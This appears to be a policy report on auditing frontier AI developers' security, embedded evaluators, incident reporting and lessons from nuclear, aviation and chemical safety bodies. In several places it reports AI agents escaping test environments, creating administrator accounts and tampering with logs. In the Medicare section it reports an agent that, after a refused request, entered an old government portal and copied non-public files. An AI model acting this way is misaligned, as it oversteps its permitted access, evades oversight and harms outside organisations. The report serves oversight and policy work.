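| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to model internals, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several teams | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving them |
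| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, authority to examine any system, continuous monitoring, relevant internal messages | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus attestation, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has an evasion method unknown to the designers |

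At AAL-1, auditors can find glaring problems. AAL-2 should also reveal negligence, such as a company not following its own policy. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to deal with deliberate deception, and AAL-4 should work even if a well-resourced company tries hard to cheat.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

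### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that nobody can copy its model's weights without a second person's approval. Brundage and colleagues don't discuss this example, but their descriptions of the levels show roughly how auditors would treat it.

The claim that nobody can take the weights out without approval is much stronger than the claim that nobody has. To verify it, auditors need to know every place that holds the weights, including backups and checkpoints, every way to get a file out, and who could switch off the approval system. The claim has to cover AI agents as well as people. OpenAI's escaped agents created administrator accounts, and an agent with two suitable accounts might be able to approve its own request.

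At AAL-1, auditors would read the policy, get a written statement from the company and interview a few key people. The main technical evidence at this level is query access to the model, which doesn't show who can copy it. The auditors might notice that the policy leaves out checkpoints, but they would probably miss an emergency account that lets one administrator skip the approval, unless somebody mentioned it. The written statement might omit the account because the company is lying or because the manager who signed it doesn't know the account exists.

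At AAL-2, auditors would compare a sample of transfers with the approval records and question the engineers who run the storage systems. They could also have testers try to move a dummy file with only one approval, which would probably expose the emergency account on any system they tested.

An auditor's chance of finding violations depends on the sample size. If staff made 2,000 transfers in a year, ten of them without a second approval, an auditor who checked 60 at random would have about a 26% chance of finding at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check about 520. A computer can check all 2,000 if the logs are in a suitable format, so a standard should require one. Even then, the check would miss any copy that was never logged. For example, a research cluster that the auditors didn't examine might hold a recent checkpoint and have no approval system.

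AAL-3 would let auditors examine every cluster. They could make their own inventory of the weights, match approvals against separate records of data leaving each system, and receive an alert whenever someone changed the approval software. A 2-terabyte transfer with no approval would then be hard to miss. A theft could still go unnoticed if the thief hid the weights in ordinary traffic over several months, or erased the transfer from both sets of records. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs in July, so auditors can't dismiss the second possibility.

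At AAL-4, the storage servers would attest that they run software that rejects any request with fewer than two approvals. Several teams would independently inspect data centres without warning and take apart some chips to look for tampering. A false claim could go undetected only through a very unusual failure, such as an undiscovered flaw in the cryptography. No one can do this yet for a frontier model. The closest trial that Brundage and colleagues describe used secure areas on Nvidia's H100 chips so that Anthropic and the UK's AISI could each protect their secrets during an evaluation. It involved only small systems outside production.

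For this claim, AAL-2 with a full comparison of the logs would probably catch the most likely failures, shortcuts and oversights. The higher levels are justified mainly when outsiders have reason to suspect deception, or when an undetected theft would be exceptionally harmful. Even if the claim were true, two employees could collude to steal the weights, or a thief could trick the second approver. A standard would need other rules for those cases.

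### Who has been let inside

The METR and Redwood investigators who examined the attack on Hugging Face had only six days at OpenAI, while even an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. This is a bigger problem for what the investigators may have missed than for what they reported, because a person can check a transcript that an agent has flagged.

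On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic has so far come closer to keeping its promise.

#### Anthropic

In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space, and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch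 report, adds that METR may say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

These terms match the pledge fairly closely, but only METR has them. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

#### OpenAI

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and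 monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics argue that this is much less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen them over time. The company can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, according to Mother Jones.

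The publication terms are better. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a generally critical commentary by thezvi, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Critics are right that no real employee works under such restrictions, but OpenAI can't easily hide the restrictions.

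The scope of these assessments limits their use for checking a security standard more than the assessors' access does. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They may reveal something about containment, but none of the announced projects would check who can copy the model weights.

#### Government institutes

The UK's AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) for the British defence think tank RUSI. AISI's US counterpart, CAISI, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding problems that developers then fixed before release. These tests mostly measure what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, so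 they leave the developer's own security largely unexamined.

Governments also struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new models. Computing power can limit how many attempts evaluators run and how long they let a model work, but it doesn't seem to have been the main constraint on AISI's Zero Energy test. Twelve runs at the median price would cost about $2,000, which is little compared with the months of work spent building the range. Computing costs would matter more in tests that retrain a model or need hundreds of long attempts.

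### The security risk of access

Anyone who can inspect a developer's defences could also leak details of them, or lose a password that lets an attacker in. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access contributes to each threat. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table shows some of their ratings.

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins |
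|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and read the outputs | Medium | Not applicable | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

Google supported the project, and staff of frontier developers took part in the workshops, so companies with an interest in limiting access had input. The ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Still, Hurel and colleagues use the matrix to argue for safer access and explicitly reject a blanket restriction.

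The paper's table is designed for people who test models, and a security audit can often manage with less access. To check the two-person rule, auditors need logs, settings and lists of accounts, but not the weights themselves, so the infrastructure row is the closest match and stolen logins are the main worry. The paper's remedies include hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically, records of each session, and a check of the evaluator's own security before it gets access. Auditors could also study network maps at the developer's offices without taking copies away.

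These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it. Outside companies were involved in all of Anthropic's known breaches and in the reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. AAL-3 is the hardest case because auditors have full access to every model for years, so an attacker who compromised them could learn almost everything. Even in a high-level audit, it makes sense to give auditors only the access they need to check the claim under review.

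### Who pays and who is qualified

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Accenture has many other clients, so it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

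The auditor independence rules used in finance would be hard to copy. Under some of them, an auditor's independence is considered doubtful if more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees come from one client. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and an auditor that specialised in them and had five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could also work for companies outside frontier AI.

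They also say that an auditor's payment must not depend on the result, but that this is not enough because the auditor may still hope for more work. At AAL-3 and above, they want the money to come from someone other than the audited company. An independent body could, for example, collect fees from all developers and assign the auditors. Non-profits that use their own funds avoid the payment problem, but they still need the developer to give them access, and they aren't fully independent if the developer can end that access after an unwelcome report.

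The shortage of people may be harder to fix. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier developer (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about auditing a whole company, but six people could check a two-person rule. The investigation at OpenAI also shows that auditors can't yet rely on AI agents to do the rest of the reading.

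A single organisation, METR, is embedded at Anthropic, has two assessments to carry out at OpenAI, and investigates incidents at both. Its experience should help it compare the companies, but a mistake in its methods could affect every result. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading an audit of any company whose shares they own, but would let them contribute specialist work if they disclose those shares.

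More people are qualified to audit conventional security than measures that require AI expertise, because penetration testers already check access controls and networks in other industries. A shared standard could therefore start with conventional requirements, such as the two-person rule, and add those that need AI expertise as more qualified auditors become available.

### How long a pass lasts and who can read the findings

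Brundage and colleagues want the frequency of checks to match how quickly the thing being checked can change. Auditors would review slow-changing areas, such as management and security culture, once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a major release or incident. Software would continuously monitor settings that can change quickly, because an administrator can switch off an approval system minutes after the auditors leave.

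A certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changed materially. For the two-person rule, the conditions might include the version of the approval software and the list of systems that hold weights. Material changes are harder to define for AI behaviour, because models change often and sometimes subtly. If every small update cancelled a certificate, developers would have little reason to seek one.

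Publishing detailed findings about a weakness can help attackers. But secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment and competition, so outsiders can't easily tell why a company keeps findings secret.

Secrecy can make an outside assessment harder to check, as it did with METR's November 2026 analysis of Anthropic. The analysis found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as accepting that heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the redactions included some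 of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on those findings.

Security audits may need less secrecy than this. Auditors could report that they tried 14 ways to copy a dummy file with only one approval, that one of them worked, and that the developer closed it on a given date. This would give customers a good deal of information while revealing very little to attackers. The public version should state the assurance level and list anything the developer refused to show the auditors. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive it and could inspect the audit itself, so the public would not have to rely on a single auditor's word.

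## Sharing incidents and threat information

Outsiders can learn from an audit whether a developer follows the existing rules. An incident may reveal a gap in those rules, and other developers may well have the same gap. They can close it before they have a similar incident, but only if someone tells them about it.

### From one alert to everyone's controls

Suppose a developer's monitoring shows that an agent has left its test environment and logged in to a university's server. Staff stop the run, confirm that the login was real, and classify the event by severity, cause and whom it affected.

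The university needs to know when the agent logged in and which account it used, so that it can search its own records. A government agency needs enough detail to look for other victims. Other developers need to know how the agent got out, but not which university it reached, so that they can look for the same weakness in their own test environments and fix it.

A developer that treats security as a purely internal matter classifies the event, repairs its own environment, and tells outsiders only if it chooses to or the law requires it. The university may never search its records, and other developers keep running tests with the same weakness.

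The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, usually voluntary, and goes in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined kind of event. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. The brief lists affected parties only under incident response and sets no deadline for notifying them.

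How an event is classified can determine whether anyone outside the developer hears about it. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes these as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the definition excludes agents hijacked through instructions hidden in the text they read. The distinction is useful for finding the cause, but the victim suffers the same break-in either way. A developer should therefore tell the victim before it has established the cause.

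Without common definitions, people can't agree on how many incidents there have been. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* cites a database with 30 incidents since 2022. The Mitiga executive thinks that four frontier developers alone have had more than 80. The security company Manifold lists 59 between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* These counts cover different things, so comparing them can't show whether incidents are becoming more common.

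In Manifold's list, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, which other developers most need to know, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells AI security, so it benefits from concern about these incidents. But its list leaves out incidents that companies kept private.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

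Developers already have a private channel for some of this information. In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information.

| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Flaws in frontier models | Prompts that get around safeguards, poisoned training data |
| Threats to frontier models | Who is trying to gain access to a model or manipulate it, and how |
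| Capabilities of concern | Abilities related to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or acting autonomously |

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. For example, a member could use a rival's list of dangerous prompts to improve its own filters, but not to make a better coding product. This restriction makes sharing less risky for competitors.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in cybersecurity and biology. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had called the details of the agreement's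 implementation and use unclear. The update answers part of this criticism by confirming that members share information, but it doesn't give the number of warnings, how quickly members sent them, or an example of a warning that led to a particular fix. The Forum could publish the number and speed of warnings without helping an attacker.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither are Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring what it could share with governments. Outside testers such as Irregular are another important absence, since a firm that works for several developers could both provide useful warnings and act on them.

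The agreement doesn't oblige members to share anything in particular, or to tell governments or victims about an incident. The Frontier Model Forum's slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), state that the Forum "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The three categories also don't fit the incidents of 2026 well. A member could describe an agent's escape as a capability of concern, but none of the categories is mainly about a developer's own model harming an outsider.

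The agreement was more than a year old when OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May 2026. If OpenAI sent a warning through the Forum, it didn't prompt Anthropic to search its own records before July.

Sharing also achieves little unless recipients act on what they learn. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that developers could revise their safety levels or emergency plans in response to information from others. A shared standard could make this verifiable by requiring each developer to answer a serious warning within, say, two weeks. The answer would record what the developer checked, found and changed, and an auditor could later compare it with the logs. Two weeks seems feasible for an urgent check, since Anthropic found its first three breaches within a day of starting to look.

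### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. When a system refused its request for data, the agent got into an older portal run by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. The portal held statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent copied non-public statistics and internal files. The data were aggregated, and the government believes the agent did not access personal information.

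| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent got into the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing its models' activity in training | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the government | 84 |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, received an alert | 89 |

The least certain date is the last, which comes from *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, an Albanian article that cites Reuters. But Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC, also reports that the message took several days to reach the government's cyber specialists.

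OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect the access for 54 days. The company then took another 30 days to tell the government, even though it knew what had happened. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister met Sam Altman about a week before OpenAI's email arrived. The government's own delay added five more days. OpenAI had emailed a general address for reporting security flaws, which staff reportedly checked once a day, so the message probably sat there for most of that time before someone passed it on.

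A rule that gave developers 48 hours to report after discovering an incident would have brought the notice forward from 10 September to 13 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that. Such a rule could also reward a developer for searching its logs slowly, because the 48 hours would start only when it found something. A standard would therefore need to set how often developers must search their logs as well as how soon they must report.

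OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another case of unauthorised access. This suggests a short deadline is practical, although OpenAI was under unusual political pressure by then.

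#### What the Rapid Review recommended

The Australian government ordered a Rapid Review of the incident and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the two that matter most for incident reporting. One was to consider mandatory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. The other, Recommendation 4, was to explore protection for those who report incidents and vulnerabilities, modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules. These rules restrict when authorities can use a company's disclosure against it in enforcement action.

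The government hasn't settled the difficult parts of either recommendation: how long companies would have to report an incident, which incidents would count, and how much protection those companies would get. It plans to do so in legislation.

Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone. A duty would also have to cover the quality of the notice. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not.

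### What could go wrong with sharing

Companies have good legal reasons to say little about incidents. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures* notes that US laws on unauthorised computer access may be relevant to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into its incidents. Given these risks, lawyers may well advise the next developer that has an incident to disclose as little as possible.

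Limited-use protection would reduce this problem, but it should cover only what a company reports. If it also covered what the company's agents did, a company could escape punishment for any break-in by reporting it promptly. Protection is most valuable for near misses, since nobody outside the company would normally discover them. When an agent has entered someone else's system, a penalty for not reporting it seems more appropriate.

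The Forum also warns against letting participation in a sharing group trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less with the group. This concern is reasonable, but a complete exemption would let a company discuss a break-in with competitors without telling the victim. The duty could instead depend on the event itself, whether or not the company had shared it with the group.

Sensitive details can also leak. *Incident reporting for AI safety* argues that it is dangerous to share details of an active threat before someone has fixed it. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking a detail, the chance of a leak is about 6% with six recipients and 78% with 150.

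This is a much stronger reason not to tell everyone than not to tell the victim, who needs the details to repair the damage. When agents in one of AISI's tests targeted real people through GitHub, AISI told GitHub before publishing anything. GitHub suspended the account an agent had created, helped remove what the agent had left behind, and notified the affected users. Other developers could receive a description of the weakness without a working exploit, and the public could get a fuller account after the repair.

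Too many reports could hide the important ones. Meserole told Congress that sharing channels should prioritise meaningful, actionable information, and the Forum makes the same argument against broad definitions of an incident. The definition greatly affects the number of reports. The first scan in Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and reporting them all would have been useless, whereas a duty to report only confirmed break-ins would have produced four reports.

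The Forum would leave the sharing of near misses voluntary. But a rule that covered only actual harm would have excluded OpenAI's observation in May, a near miss that was probably one of the year's most useful warnings. Developers could instead send a short report in a fixed format whenever an agent gets outside its permitted environment, even if it does no damage. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how staff contained it, and the effects. Recipients could then easily sort the reports by severity without reading each one closely.

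The Forum points out that short deadlines can also produce unreliable reports if they require a full analysis. Anthropic's experience supports this, since it later revised its first explanation of its own breaches. The first notice could therefore cover only which system the agent reached, when, through which account, and whether it still had access. An explanation of the cause could follow weeks later.

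### Warning and equipping other sectors

AI developers can also help defenders who have never had an incident. On 27 August 2026, a group of AI, cloud, security, telecoms and financial companies called for collective action in a letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Business Standard counted more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and the number had passed 150 by the time TechInformed published *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, makes separate requests of four groups.

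| Group | What the letter asks for |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat cyber defence as urgent, fix the worst weaknesses, check that the fixes work |
| Security companies and technology partners | Test defences against frontier AI, help essential services install tools, share threat information |
| Governments | Fund defence of essential services, coordinate responses, widen access to defensive AI, impose costs on attackers |
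| Frontier AI companies | Provide model access, money, training and hands-on help, make agents traceable, share threat assessments |

These are sensible requests, but the letter sets no deadlines. It asks frontier companies for "significant funding" without saying how much, so nobody can tell whether a signatory has done its part. It also doesn't clearly ask them to notify the victims of their own agents. OpenAI had known about the Medicare access for 16 days when the letter came out, and it took another 14 days to tell Australia.

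Two months earlier, on 22 June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries had told business leaders to prepare for more capable AI attacks, adding, "The timeline is not years, it is months." According to Cybersecurity Dive, they recommended exposing fewer systems to attack, installing patches faster, removing or isolating vulnerable old systems, managing identities better, and practising responses to breaches. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) adds that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months.

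OpenAI's agent had got into the old Medicare portal four days before that warning. The advice on old systems was sound, but Services Australia couldn't have known from a general warning that this particular portal needed attention. OpenAI could have told them if it had been watching its agent more closely.

#### Early access for defenders

Two programmes give defenders access to powerful models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing brings together companies such as Apple, Cisco, Microsoft and Nvidia to secure critical software, and Anthropic has promised to share what it learns with the wider industry. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber sorts users into several tiers, from ordinary users securing their own code to organisations that protect many others. Users who want more capable or permissive models must accept stricter vetting and monitoring.

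OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues against restricting such models to very few approved partners, because attackers will use whatever tools they can get. Wider access helps more defenders but also creates more accounts that an attacker could steal or misuse. A narrow programme can still help people outside it if its participants make widely used software and their customers install the fixes.

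Small hospitals and water utilities often have trouble with that last step. OpenAI accepts that many of them can't operate frontier cyber models themselves, so it plans to reach them through intermediaries, including companies that run other organisations' security, industry bodies and government-supported programmes. This is more realistic than giving every water utility an account, but the plan sets no target number of organisations or deadline. The August letter suggests measuring progress by the number of organisations protected, a useful figure that the companies running these programmes could publish.

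These organisations may need help with patching before they need access to a better model. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports an Australian government warning of a "vulnerability storm", in which people discover new flaws faster than organisations can patch them. For a hospital with two IT staff, a model that finds 50 more flaws mostly makes the backlog longer. A short list of the most urgent fixes, and someone to help install them, would probably do more good. Meserole recommends building on the information-sharing centres that many industries already have. These centres seem better placed to provide such a list than an AI developer that has never dealt with the hospital.

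Small organisations also depend more on being told about a break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed its models' intrusions, and a small hospital probably wouldn't either. A developer on another continent may not know whom to call at the hospital. It could alert the national cyber agency at the same time as it tries the hospital, using a contact point agreed in advance and staffed around the clock.

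## Shared safety bodies in other industries

No frontier developer has yet worked under a shared security standard, so the nearest evidence comes from other industries. Companies in those industries usually accepted a common safety body after an accident or scandal that hurt all of them.

| Body | Started | What prompted it | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | 1979 | The Three Mile Island accident | US nuclear utilities |
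| Aviation Safety Reporting System | 1976 | The crash of TWA Flight 514 | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | Late 1990s | Fatal crashes in 1996 | Airlines, manufacturers, unions, government |
| Responsible Care (US programme) | 1989 | The Bhopal gas leak and falling public trust | Members of the chemical trade association |
| PCI DSS | 2004 | Card theft and conflicting rules | Businesses that handle payment-card data |
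| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | 2007; predecessor 1939 | The 1929 crash and the reforms after it | Nearly all US brokers that deal with the public |

Safety improved in several of these industries, but the shared safety bodies may not have been the cause. An accident also makes managers more careful, leads governments to tighten rules, and gives engineers a reason to redesign equipment.

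### Nuclear power

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission concluded that utilities needed to do more than obey the government's rules and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". The industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes INPO as having no legal authority over the utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues licences and penalties. INPO evaluates each plant about every 17 months against objectives that go beyond the NRC's minimum, and each utility decides how to meet them. It also studies events at individual plants and warns other operators if the same thing could happen to them.

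INPO makes sure that chief executives know the results of its plant evaluations. They must attend a meeting about them, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session where they see the plants ranked from best to worst. The chairman of one power company told people in the oil industry who hoped to copy INPO that he was always clear about the state of his nuclear plant, but less clear about two of his coal units.

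INPO can also impose costs on companies. During its first 15 years, it persuaded some to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Its rating of a plant affects what the owner pays the industry's collective insurer. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice passed its own assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

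The public can't read INPO's evaluations. The NRC's resident inspectors had to read them, but could not keep copies or use them as a basis for enforcement. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections, although in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of team inspection because INPO was doing similar work. Over the two years before GAO's review, the NRC also decided about 12 times not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the operators, so the public did not get those warnings. The NRC published about 90 notices a year, which means roughly one notice in 16 went unpublished.

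The advocacy group Public Citizen was much more critical. It compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's own assessments of the same plants and accused the NRC of failing to address problems in all eight areas that INPO had evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Public Citizen opposed nuclear power, so it was hardly neutral, but few outsiders could check its accusation because INPO's reports are confidential.

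Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known favourable account of INPO. According to King and Lenox, Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO probably did make plants safer, but nobody can say by how much. All the utilities joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own requirements after the accident, and operators gained experience. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, which both INPO and the NRC had missed.

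### Aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. OpenAI was in a similar position to United in May 2026, when its staff knew that agents had reached the internet but other developers did not know.

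The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded by funding a confidential reporting system. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names, warns the industry about urgent hazards and publishes a searchable collection of reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection encourages people to report near misses, but it doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

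The Commercial Aviation Safety Team works on hazards that affect the whole industry. Its members study accidents and flight data, estimate how much each possible remedy would reduce the risk, and agree on the most useful ones. Members mostly adopt these voluntarily, though the FAA can make a remedy compulsory. The team aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and reported a fall of 83%. But the team can't take credit for the whole reduction, because in those years the FAA also required better terrain-warning equipment and airlines replaced old aircraft.

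Flying had become much safer before the safety team existed. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked to other industries for ideas, reported that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991. Airlines flew ten to twenty times as much by then, so the risk per flight had fallen by about 97 or 98%. Jet engines, radar and public regulation must account for much of this, since more than half of the period had passed before the reporting system began.

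The commission also praised an arrangement that gives the FAA access to scarce expertise by letting engineers employed by Boeing and other manufacturers approve technical data on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, later killed 346 people, and congressional investigators criticised how much the FAA had delegated to Boeing. A regulator that relies on a company's experts still needs enough experts of its own to notice their mistakes.

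### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides the best data. Some companies joined its programme and others didn't, and US law required both groups to report their toxic emissions.

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of the chemical industry in the US fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash argues that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that seem unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The US chemical industry's trade association made its code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

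Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but didn't specify what the practices had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could choose the amount, and using less office paper might have been enough. Each year the chief executive signed a self-assessment and sent it to the association, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

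#### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. Large factories usually emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so raw totals would have been misleading. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and estimated the expected emissions for a facility of a given size and type. They compared each facility's actual emissions with that estimate and measured how the difference changed from year to year.

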